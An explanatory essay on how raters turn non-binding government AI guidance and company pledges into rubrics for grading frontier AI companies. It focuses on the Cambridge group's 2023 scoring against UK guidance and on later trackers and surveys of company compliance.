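# How non-binding government guidance becomes a benchmark for grading AI companies

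## What is soft law, and which government texts are used to grade AI companies?

Soft law is a lawyers' term for guidance, codes, pledges and standards that state how someone should act but carry no legal penalty of their own. For example, the UK's chief medical officers advise adults who drink regularly to stay within 14 units of alcohol a week, about six pints of beer. There is no fine for drinking more, but doctors ask patients about their drinking with that figure in mind, and official health surveys use it as a benchmark to count the adults who exceed it.

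Something similar has happened in artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have issued many voluntary texts for frontier developers, the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These texts include Canada's code of conduct and the eleven points agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies. Outside groups have graded the companies against several of them.

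A rater is an outside group, such as a university team, non-profit or watchdog, that publishes scores or grades of companies. Its rubric is its full set of criteria and scoring rules, and an indicator is one item in the rubric with its own score. The source text is the document the criteria come from. In 2023, for instance, several AI companies promised the White House that they would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses in their systems. A rater can turn that promise into a question about whether a company runs such a scheme and whether the scheme covers its AI models, then award or withhold the point based on public evidence. The rater does the same for every promise in the document and adds up the points to get the company's score.

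A rubric made from a government document in this way is a text-based rubric. In an expert-built rubric, the rater or its advisers choose the indicators themselves, though they may consult documents. Both approaches are older than the grading of AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues place their scoring in a tradition that includes Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how they respect users' rights.

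A safety framework is a policy that a company, rather than a government, publishes on how it will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from its models. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published such a policy that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The policies differ a good deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. Raters often grade a company's safety framework against the source text.

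### Guidance, pledges, standards and a code

The source texts fall into four kinds, and what a low score can mean depends on the kind. It can mean that a company fell short of a promise it signed, or only that it did not follow a suggestion.

Guidance makes the lightest claim on a company. On 27 October 2023, five days before the UK hosted its AI Safety Summit, ministers released the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government had already encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit, and it offered this document as a companion to them. The drafters gathered practices that some companies already followed, along with others that academics and civil society groups were still discussing, and arranged them as nine processes:

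- responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what level of risk will trigger which safeguards;
- evaluating models and red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find their faults);
- reporting on models and sharing information;
- security, including protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it;
- a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities;
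- ways to identify AI-generated material;
- research on the risks of AI;
- preventing and monitoring misuse;
- controls on training data.

The government described the document as a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and left those organisations to judge which items applied to them. It also wrote that the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". A company that ignores every item breaks no rule or promise. But the government also wanted other people to be able to "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies, which comes close to inviting them to grade those policies.

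Pledges are different because companies sign them. The Biden administration obtained the best-known set in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight promises in a few pages. Companies promised to red-team their models, work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build systems that address problems such as cancer and climate change.

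The July commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they applied to no released product on the day of signing. The White House changed this for the September group, whose commitments covered models more powerful than each company's own best model. Both groups intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring a commitment, and the White House created no mechanism to check compliance. Donald Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues point out, did not undo the companies' commitments.

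The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to verify. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, this time including Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

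A company that signs the pledge and then publishes nothing faces no penalty under it. Outsiders can see that it has published nothing, but not whether it guards its model weights properly. Signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

These texts also draw on one another, so many of the same items appear in more than one. The British drafters noted that six of their nine processes matched what leading companies had already promised in July 2023. The Seoul signatories affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House pledges nearly word for word.

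AI companies have continued to make pledges since the administration that began the practice left office. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-step accord. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted critics who found the language vague, and noted that the companies already do some of these things or had already promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description of soft law in general. No rater appears to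 have scored companies against the accord so far.

General standards have a much wider audience. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote its AI Risk Management Framework on instructions from Congress. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is intended for organisations of every size and in every sector, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can use it as readily as the company that trained the model. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out the context and the risks, measuring means assessing those risks, and managing means acting on them. Governing covers the policies and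 responsibilities that support the other three. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories.

Use of the framework is voluntary, and NIST penalises nobody for not using it. But the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), told clients that NIST publications often become standard industry practice and may be considered in due diligence reviews and regulators' inquiries. NIST is revising version 1.0, in part because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

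The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice differs from the other texts because it is tied to a statute, the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, and its most demanding provisions apply to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still meet its duties under the Act and find another way to show that it does.

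The wording is correspondingly firmer than that of the British menu, under which a company considers practices "in ways most appropriate" to its own models. Under one measure that METR quotes, signatories will define measurable tiers for each systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models), including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

### Rubric, indicator or background

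A rater can use such a text in three ways. The most thorough is to make it the rubric. Wang and colleagues did this with the eight White House pledges, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge did it with the UK's 2023 guidance. The government's document then determines, at least in outline, what is graded, and companies earn no points for topics it leaves out.

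In 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford scored major AI developers on a rubric they built from the European Parliament's proposal for the AI Act. They measured how far the companies' practices already met the proposed requirements, and used the results to advise both legislators and the companies. Wang and colleagues know of no earlier assessment of major AI companies. A draft statute is not strictly soft law, because legislators intend it to become binding. But it binds nobody until it passes, so raters can use it much like guidance.

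Also in 2023, Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke assessed AI companies' risk management against the NIST framework. The assessment was part of a larger "profile" that adapts the framework to general-purpose AI. "Profile" is NIST's term for an application of the framework's broad functions to a particular setting. A general standard usually needs some adaptation like this, because a text written for every sector contains little that is specific to training a frontier model.

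A rater can also use a text more modestly, as one indicator among many, by checking only whether a company signed it or filed a report under it. The AI Safety Index, a set of company grades from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, used the G7's code of conduct this way in 2025, with an indicator for whether a company had submitted a report under the G7's scheme. Two companies then earn the same credit for taking part, even if one has followed every point of the code and the other hardly any.

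Finally, a text can serve as background for expert graders, who read it to learn what governments expect and then use their own judgment. METR has compiled material of this kind, although it awards no grades. Under each topic, it quotes the companies' safety frameworks, followed by the matching passages of the EU Code and California's Senate Bill 53, a statute that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. An expert can use these extracts to see where a company's policy falls short of the official text, and may still think the official text is too weak.

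The table matches the texts to the assessments that used them. METR appears in it as a comparison without scores.

| Source text | Kind of text | Assessment | Use of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2023 guidance | Guidance | Leverhulme Centre review | Rubric |
| White House commitments | Signed pledges | Wang and colleagues | Rubric |
| Seoul commitments | Signed pledges | METR (no scores) | Background |
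| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | General standard | Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke | Rubric, by way of a profile |
| EU Code | Code attached to a statute | METR (no scores) | Background |
| European Parliament's draft of the AI Act | Draft statute | Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford | Rubric |
| G7 code of conduct | Guidance, with voluntary reporting | AI Safety Index | One indicator |

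## How did a UK list of possible practices become a set of company grades?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The areas of safety she listed, from capability scaling to training data, became the nine headings of the government's guidance. So the companies knew roughly which topics to cover, but not necessarily which practices the government would list under each. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates its original letter to 5 October, three weeks before the guidance came out. The government showed the companies the guidance before publishing it, but doesn't say when.

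Even the headings seem to have changed slightly between the government's request and the published list. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the government had asked about seven areas. Google DeepMind and OpenAI (2023) both answered under the heading "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", which was probably the government's original wording. The published heading is "Preventing and monitoring model misuse", and several of the practices under it, such as input and output filters, are about prevention.

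The companies' answers and the government's guidance appeared together on Friday 27 October. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's page of company policies also included a seventh, Inflection. The summit website, archived as the UK government's *Policy updates*, linked to each company's answers heading by heading, so anyone could compare Amazon's section on security with Meta's.

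People began comparing the companies with the guidance almost at once. On 31 October the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), an essay that went through the nine areas and then the companies. It called most of the government's requests "fine asks". Within days of the release, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group led from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, also graded the six companies in the press release against the guidance. Inflection did not get a grade.

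### From a menu to "best practice"

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues introduce the guidance as 42 "best practice policies" that frontier AI companies "should be following". In their title, they say the companies are not meeting "UK Government best practice".

The UK government had described its document in much weaker terms. It called the document a potential menu, not policy "that must be enacted", and wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It warned that some of the practices "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable", and that there were valuable measures it had not yet considered. In the press release, the government said it was publishing emerging processes because safety best practices "have not yet been established for frontier AI development".

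Still, the Cambridge group had some grounds for its reading. The same guidance is meant to help readers of the companies' policies understand "what good policy might look like". Most of the practices are phrased as instructions: conduct risk assessments, implement filters, prepare to pause. The press release that denied the existence of best practices also said, in its first paragraph, that the companies were publishing their policies to encourage "the sharing of best practice". It quoted an officer of the British Computer Society, who said the processes set "a new bar". According to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers told both Houses on 9 November that the overview was meant "to share best practice".

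"Best practice" is a tolerable shorthand for what the government published, but "should be following" is harder to defend because the government had said that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

The scoring removes that discretion. A company could get full marks only by meeting all 42 practices, and the scale had no mark for "does not apply". But a sensible company might partly decline some of them. The guidance suggests identity checks for customers who use a model through an API (a connection for sending requests to a model running on the company's computers), but tells companies to weigh these against privacy. It also suggests exploring watermarks for AI-generated content, but adds that watermarking may not suit every circumstance. A company that considered such a practice and rejected it for good reasons could lose the same points as one that had never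 considered it.

### The marking scheme

Counting the numbered practices under the nine headings gives 42. A company got 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet. The maximum score was 84.

| Heading in the guidance | Practices | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | 14 |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | 8 |
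| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | 6 |
| Security controls | 8 | 16 |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | 6 |
| Research on risks | 4 | 8 |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | 12 |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **42** | **84** |

Every practice had the same weight, so security counted twice as much as testing models for dangerous capabilities, only because the drafters had divided security into eight practices and testing into four. The drafters said that their nine processes were in no order of importance.

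The practices also vary greatly in scope. One, worth 2 points, is to let independent outsiders evaluate a model, especially before release. According to the guidance, these evaluators would need enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further), access to a version without its safeguards, access to related models for comparison, and freedom to discuss the results. Another practice, also worth 2 points, is "Explore the use of AI output databases", which means looking into whether to keep a searchable record of what a model has produced.

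The grades can also count the same practice twice. The guidance lists sharing details of risk assessments with government authorities under capability scaling and again under model reporting, with a cross-reference to the first entry. A company that doesn't share these details can lose points in both categories.

Fifteen people did the scoring, including the nine named authors. They came from AI safety research, governance, regulation, forecasting and the security of language models, and some were at Oxford or Cambridge. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The method borrowed from structured expert elicitation, a family of methods in which experts with different backgrounds make their own estimates and then discuss them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues do not report how often the scorers disagreed or how they settled disagreements. They put the scoring spreadsheet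 online so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

The scorers graded how clearly a company's published policy matched each practice. A company could therefore expect a low mark for a practice it followed but hadn't written down, and a high mark for one it promised but never carried out. It is hard to see what else the scorers could have done in a review finished within days, but this method does reward companies for writing at length. The review describes Amazon's answer as short and less detailed than the others.

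### The six results

The paper converts the percentages to letters, with an A from 90%, a B from 80%, and so on down to an F below 50%. The points in this table follow from the percentages, since each percentage fits only one whole number of points out of 84. The last column gives the number of practices a company with that many points can have clearly met.

| Company | Score | Points | Letter | Practices clearly met (of 42) |
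|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | 27 to 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | 20 to 31 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | 7 to 24 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | 0 to 20 |

Much of the difference between the top four companies' scores came from capability scaling. Anthropic was the only company that had published a capability scaling policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI each lost more points under this heading than under any other. The heading is worth 14 points, and Anthropic finished only 6 points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so its lead may have come entirely from publishing one document in time.

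The three companies that lost points here had all done some relevant work. Google DeepMind described a scheme that would place each model in a risk category before training, check during training whether it outperformed predictions, and attach safeguards to each category. But it said it was only exploring the scheme and that existing models were unlikely to need it. OpenAI had promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that October in its blog post *Frontier risk and preparedness*, and had set up a team to write it. The reviewers complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether the policy would set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each one, and prepare the company to pause.

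Microsoft's case shows how much a grade can depend on the scorer's reading. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, Microsoft lost points because it "simply refers to" OpenAI's unfinished policy. Microsoft did refer to that policy, but in the next paragraph it described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go before the board prior to release. The board's procedures dated from 2021, and GPT-4 had been through them. This is only a partial answer to the guidance's request for risk thresholds because, as OpenAI conceded in its own submission, the board dealt with decisions to deploy a model and not with earlier decisions about whether to train one. One point out of two would be a reasonable mark. The scorers may have given it, but they left the board out of their summary of Microsoft's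 result.

The reviewers were complimentary under other headings. They called Microsoft's security controls excellent, but suggested that it protect its model weights with multi-party authorisation, which prevents any employee from accessing them alone. They praised OpenAI's safety research, but found its security slightly weaker than that of other labs. They also singled out Google DeepMind's rule that researchers must apply to a dedicated data team before using data, including for training frontier models.

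Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, where the reviewers thought it had misread the heading as covering only users' data. But that heading is worth 8 points and Anthropic dropped 15, so it lost at least 7 elsewhere.

Amazon and Meta were well behind. Amazon had a strong section on the physical security of its data centres. Under model reporting, the reviewers found no mention of risk management or model cards (short public documents that describe a model and its limits), no consideration of sharing more with governments and no commitment to outside audits. But model reporting is worth only 6 points, and Amazon lost 35. Apart from remarking that Amazon's answer was short, the review doesn't explain most of the lost points. Meta did well on research and badly on security and misuse, which together account for a third of the points. Meta releases the weights of its models for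 anyone to download, whereas the guidance's section on misuse is mainly about models that stay on a company's own servers.

None of the six companies met the practice on inviting outsiders to examine their training data, which the guidance describes as "sensitive intellectual property". None met the practice on preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly. Google DeepMind did mention tracking deployments so that it could roll a model back, but only as a measure that riskier future models might need. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the assessors suspected was too vague to be much of a test.

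No company did particularly well at sharing information with government authorities either. The guidance contains a mitigating factor that the review doesn't mention. The UK government acknowledged that governments were still working out which institutions should receive such information, which limited what companies could share even where sharing would be desirable. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the UK's AI Safety Institute only the day before the companies' answers came out.

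### What does 82% measure?

Anthropic earned 82% of the points in the grading by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Their headline finding is that no company is meeting more than 82% of best practices, but Anthropic's share of practices met is a different number, because a practice that a company only "maybe" meets still earns a point.

Anthropic's 69 points can come about in several ways. Suppose first that the scorers gave it no zeros. Then each of the 42 practices earned at least one point, and the remaining 27 points came from practices that earned a second. In that case Anthropic clearly met 27 practices and maybe met 15. Now suppose that the scorers hardly ever used the middle mark. Then 34 practices clearly met give 68 points, one "maybe" makes 69, and Anthropic failed the other seven. More generally, if *m* is the number of practices clearly met and *n* the number maybe met, then

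2*m* + *n* = 69, with *m* + *n* no greater than 42,

and *m* can be anything from 27 to 34. As a share of the 42 practices, that is between 64% and 81%.

The review's sentence is literally true, since 81% is not more than 82%. But Anthropic was not meeting 82% of the practices, however the points were distributed, and a reader who concludes that it was could be overestimating by as much as 18 percentage points.

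The range narrows if the two practices no company met each scored zero. The other 40 practices must then account for all 69 points, so Anthropic must have clearly met at least 29, or 69% of the full list. This assumption may be wrong, because a practice that no company clearly met could still be one that a company "maybe" meets. Checking it requires the item-by-item marks in the paper's spreadsheet, not just the totals.

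It is much less clear what the lower scores mean. Meta's 40 points could mean that it clearly met 20 practices and failed the other 22, or that it met hardly any outright and gave a half-convincing answer on nearly all of them. The two cases would need quite different advice, because the first company has made definite choices about what it will and won't do, while the second has written a vague document.

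The companies' ranges also overlap. Google DeepMind could have clearly met 31 practices and Anthropic 27, which would reverse their order if only clear successes counted. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and Anthropic's published scaling policy is a reason to think it didn't. The broad division between the top four companies and the bottom two is more reliable. Amazon can have clearly met at most 24 practices, fewer than Anthropic's minimum, although it could still overtake the other three of the top four on this count if they had a great many half marks.

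Small differences in score deserve less attention than they tend to get. OpenAI scored one point lower than Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which is the difference between "meets" and "maybe meets" on a single practice. Anthropic would have received a C instead of a B with two fewer points, and Meta would have received an E instead of an F with two more.

### What the authors claimed, and what followed

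The authors called their work a rapid review and asked for more detailed analyses and for criticism of their approach and results. They hoped that comparing companies would push the companies towards firmer commitments and more openness, show them where to improve, and encourage a "race to the top" on safety. Their first priority was for the remaining companies to publish capability scaling policies.

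The reviewers also concluded that the results showed a need for regulation to ensure best practices. The scores only weakly support this. The government published its list on the same day as the answers the reviewers marked, and Anthropic had sent its answers to the government three weeks earlier. Voluntary guidance had had no time to work, so a low score in October 2023 could not show that it had failed. The review could, however, provide a baseline for later comparison.

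To a large extent, the companies lost points for things they had never promised to do. Six of the nine headings matched what leading companies had promised the White House in July, and three months is long enough to make a start on those. The other three, capability scaling, misuse and data controls, went beyond the July pledges. Four of the six companies lost most of their points under one of these three headings, and this was partly true of Meta. Both of the practices that no company met also fall under them. Someone who favours regulation might say that this is the problem with relying on promises, which is a better argument for regulation than the scores provide.

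Within weeks, OpenAI closed the gap that the reviewers most wanted closed. On 18 December, Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported on a 27-page "preparedness framework", OpenAI's new name for the policy it had promised in October. OpenAI would rate each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. The framework supplied much of what the reviewers had found missing, including the thresholds. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, including all six that had been graded.

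The grades probably deserve little of the credit for these policies. OpenAI had announced its policy before the reviewers marked it down for not having one, and Google DeepMind was already preparing its own. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 then gave the slower companies a public deadline.

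## Why do raters take their criteria from governments instead of writing their own?

The fifteen people who graded six companies in October 2023 included AI safety researchers and regulation experts, so they could presumably have written their own list of good practices. They say little about why they didn't. The government had released its practices and the companies' policies on the same day, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that "the natural question" was whether the policies matched the practices.

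Other raters say a little more about their reasons, mostly that they want to hold companies to their commitments. There are four plausible reasons to use a government's text. It may lend authority to a small group's grades, companies may find it awkward to reject criteria they have accepted, an official list may look more neutral than a private one, and raters save a lot of work by not writing their own. Raters state parts of this reasoning themselves. The rest is inference from their behavior and from research on other fields.

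### Borrowed legitimacy

Sociologists call an organisation legitimate if people generally see what it does as proper. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three grounds for legitimacy. People may think the organisation serves their interests (pragmatic legitimacy), morally approve of it (moral legitimacy), or take it so much for granted that they hardly think about it (cognitive legitimacy). A watchdog founded a few years ago can expect people to ask often what right it has to judge companies, whereas few people ever ask what right a court has to try a burglar.

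Legal scholar Julia Black's 2008 paper *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* applied these ideas to bodies that regulate without legal power, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry. A state regulator can use the law to make companies change their behaviour, but these bodies have to find another way. Black adds that people accept organisations in particular roles, so they may be happy for a campaign group to lobby but object if it starts to regulate. One remedy is for the group to link itself to a body its audience already respects.

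This fits AI raters fairly well. Writing safety standards for an industry is close to a regulator's job, which nobody has given to a university team or a small non-profit. Checking companies against a ministry's list is much closer to what people expect a watchdog to do.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, came closest to giving this as a reason. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's scaling policy with the UK guidance, which they described as the most detailed available from "an authoritative source". They also proposed numerical limits on acceptable risk, but called these tentative and wrote that a government or industry body should ultimately set the standard ones. Their example of an industry body was the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, so the authority they had in mind did not have to be a government.

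The Cambridge group's motive is only inferred. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues put "UK Government best practice" in their title, but they never say that they needed the government's authority.

Borrowing from another organisation wins acceptance only among people who respect that organisation. Black's example of a failure is ICANN, which manages internet domain names. It modelled its procedures on those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which internet specialists widely accept, but gained little acceptance by doing so. The UK government's list also had doubters. In the week of the summit, Jack Stilgoe argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that nobody should rely on responsible capability scaling, one of the list's headings, for "an honest assessment of AI risk". A reader who agrees with him will not be impressed by a high mark for capability scaling, even if a government drafted the heading.

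### Can a company reject criteria that it signed?

A company that has signed a pledge can dispute a rater's reading of it, but can hardly call the pledge irrelevant. Raters give this reason openly. For example, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, wants to ensure that companies "aren't profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they fail to keep.

The Midas Project built its Seoul Commitment Tracker on this idea. The tracker went online on 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due, and covered the original sixteen companies. Ten of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The Midas Project praised several companies for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, but found every company's risk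 thresholds vague.

The letter grades must reflect something besides whether a company did what it had signed. If ten companies fell short on at least one component, the other six met them all, yet none of those six scored above a B-minus. At the launch, the tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the policies. A company could fairly dismiss its grade as an opinion, but it would have more trouble dismissing the finding that it had missed a deadline it had agreed to.

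Some companies met the deadline with frameworks containing exceptions that the Seoul text does not have. Meta promised security against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google made its adoption of the protocols in its framework conditional, in part, on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Companies probably prefer this to attacking the pledge, because they can publish a framework, say that they have kept their word, and leave the raters to argue about the exceptions.

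Other signatories didn't publish a framework. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of companies with a framework included ten of the sixteen companies on AGORA's copy of the commitments. It did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions the tracker in an account of the Seoul commitments. Black describes how linked organisations can give each other legitimacy. This looks like a small example, since a watchdog used a text that governments had announced and an intergovernmental body then cited the watchdog.

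### What companies replied when asked

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested companies' cooperation more directly by writing to them about an accord on AI and elections. Twenty-seven technology companies signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. It is a pledge by companies, not a government text, so it helps separate the effect of a company's signature from the effect of a government's name on the document.

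In December 2024 the Center asked all 27 signatories for a statement of their progress, if possible commitment by commitment. It asked companies that had also signed the White House pledges about those too, although the ratings it published cover only the elections accord. Twelve companies replied, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The correspondence it released opens with a reply from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025) and also contains these others:

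| Company | Date of reply | What the company sent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 18 December | A pointer to its October update on elections |
| LG AI Research | 13 January | An account of its AI courses and its research on detecting AI-generated images |
| Arm | 16 January | One paragraph on technology for tracing where content comes from |
| Inflection | 16 January | An answer under each of the eight White House pledges |
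| Google | 17 January | A pointer to its earlier update on the elections accord, and an answer under each White House pledge |
| Amazon | 28 January | A general statement on responsible AI, with no mention of elections |

None of the six questioned the Center's right to ask or the relevance of the commitments. Amazon, which replied twelve days late, wrote that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Inflection was unusually frank in admitting that it had no formal watermarking system and was still "exploring" ways to have independent experts evaluate its models, which is part of the first White House pledge.

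Google's answer was the longest, and it shows how easily a company can fill in a form like this by citing other pledges it has signed. Google listed its signing of the Seoul commitments as evidence that it had kept the pledge to share information about risks. For the pledge to help users recognise AI-generated content, it listed its signing of the elections accord.

The companies that replied accepted the yardstick, but fifteen of the 27 did not reply. When Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked about the same accord in May, 85% of the companies gave him at least some information. Companies probably take a senator more seriously than a non-profit. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since the Center wrote six weeks after the US election and a week before Christmas, and some companies may have felt that they had already answered. However, signing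 the accord evidently wasn't enough to make companies keen to account for themselves, since fewer than half of the signatories reported progress through its website when they had the opportunity in September, before the election.

The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and it accepted companies' claims without checking them. It also rated companies that did not reply. According to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings were given because a company had submitted no report. Anthropic replied to Warner but got a "not met" for the one commitment out of eight that it left out, on educating the public. The ratings are therefore a much better measure of how willing companies were to reply than of what they did to protect elections.

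Journalists who asked about the White House pledges got a similar response. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the Cambridge group's nine authors, said that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a test the pledges specifically mention. A Meta spokesperson conceded that the company did not run this test but said it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities. Meta did not dispute the criterion itself. An Amazon vice president had recently called the pledges "a foundation" for work with governments around the world. Companies have little reason to attack these criteria, though. Stein-Perlman also said the wording was so loose that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments.

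Companies also cooperate with some raters who write their own criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic scorecard of how much developers disclose about their models. Seven of the thirteen companies (54%) in its December 2025 edition submitted reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The Brennan Center's figure was 44%. The companies and the questions were different and the numbers are small, so the comparison doesn't show that raters get better cooperation by writing their own criteria. But companies clearly will take part without having signed anything first.

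Signing a commitment limits how a company can dispute a bad grade. Meta could tell the Stanford researchers that they were asking for the wrong information, but it had promised to publish a safety framework, so it could not credibly tell the Midas Project that such frameworks were a bad idea.

### Rules as a defence against suspicion

A company with a bad grade can also say that the grader is biased. In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* and again in the article *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), the historian Theodore Porter argues that people in the grader's position insist on impersonal rules in response to distrust. Members of a secure, close-knit profession can rely on judgment and unwritten understandings, but people who have to satisfy suspicious outsiders need a procedure that the outsiders can inspect.

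Porter's examples come mostly from American government. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that a company's figures were often misleading on their own and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgment. They lost to regulators, who wanted standard categories so that investors would trust the accounts. The profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Similarly, from 1936 the US Army Corps of Engineers had to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded the costs. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from canals and public dams, challenged its figures at congressional hearings, and the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail. Porter thinks the engineers adopted uniform rules because powerful rivals were attacking their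 judgment, not because engineers naturally love quantifying everything.

AI raters are in a weaker position than the Corps because they have no official standing and grade some of the richest companies in the world. They might reasonably prefer a list that nobody can accuse them of inventing. No rater discussed here gives neutrality as its reason for choosing a government text, though, so this motive is inferred. The best evidence for it is the care some of them took over procedure. The Cambridge group had at least two people check each score. The Brennan Center did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive content. It also marked companies more strictly where the accord's wording was binding than where it only gave examples.

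Regulators and Congress imposed rules on Porter's accountants and engineers, who could not get out of them, whereas an AI rater chooses which rulebook to use and can switch to another next year.

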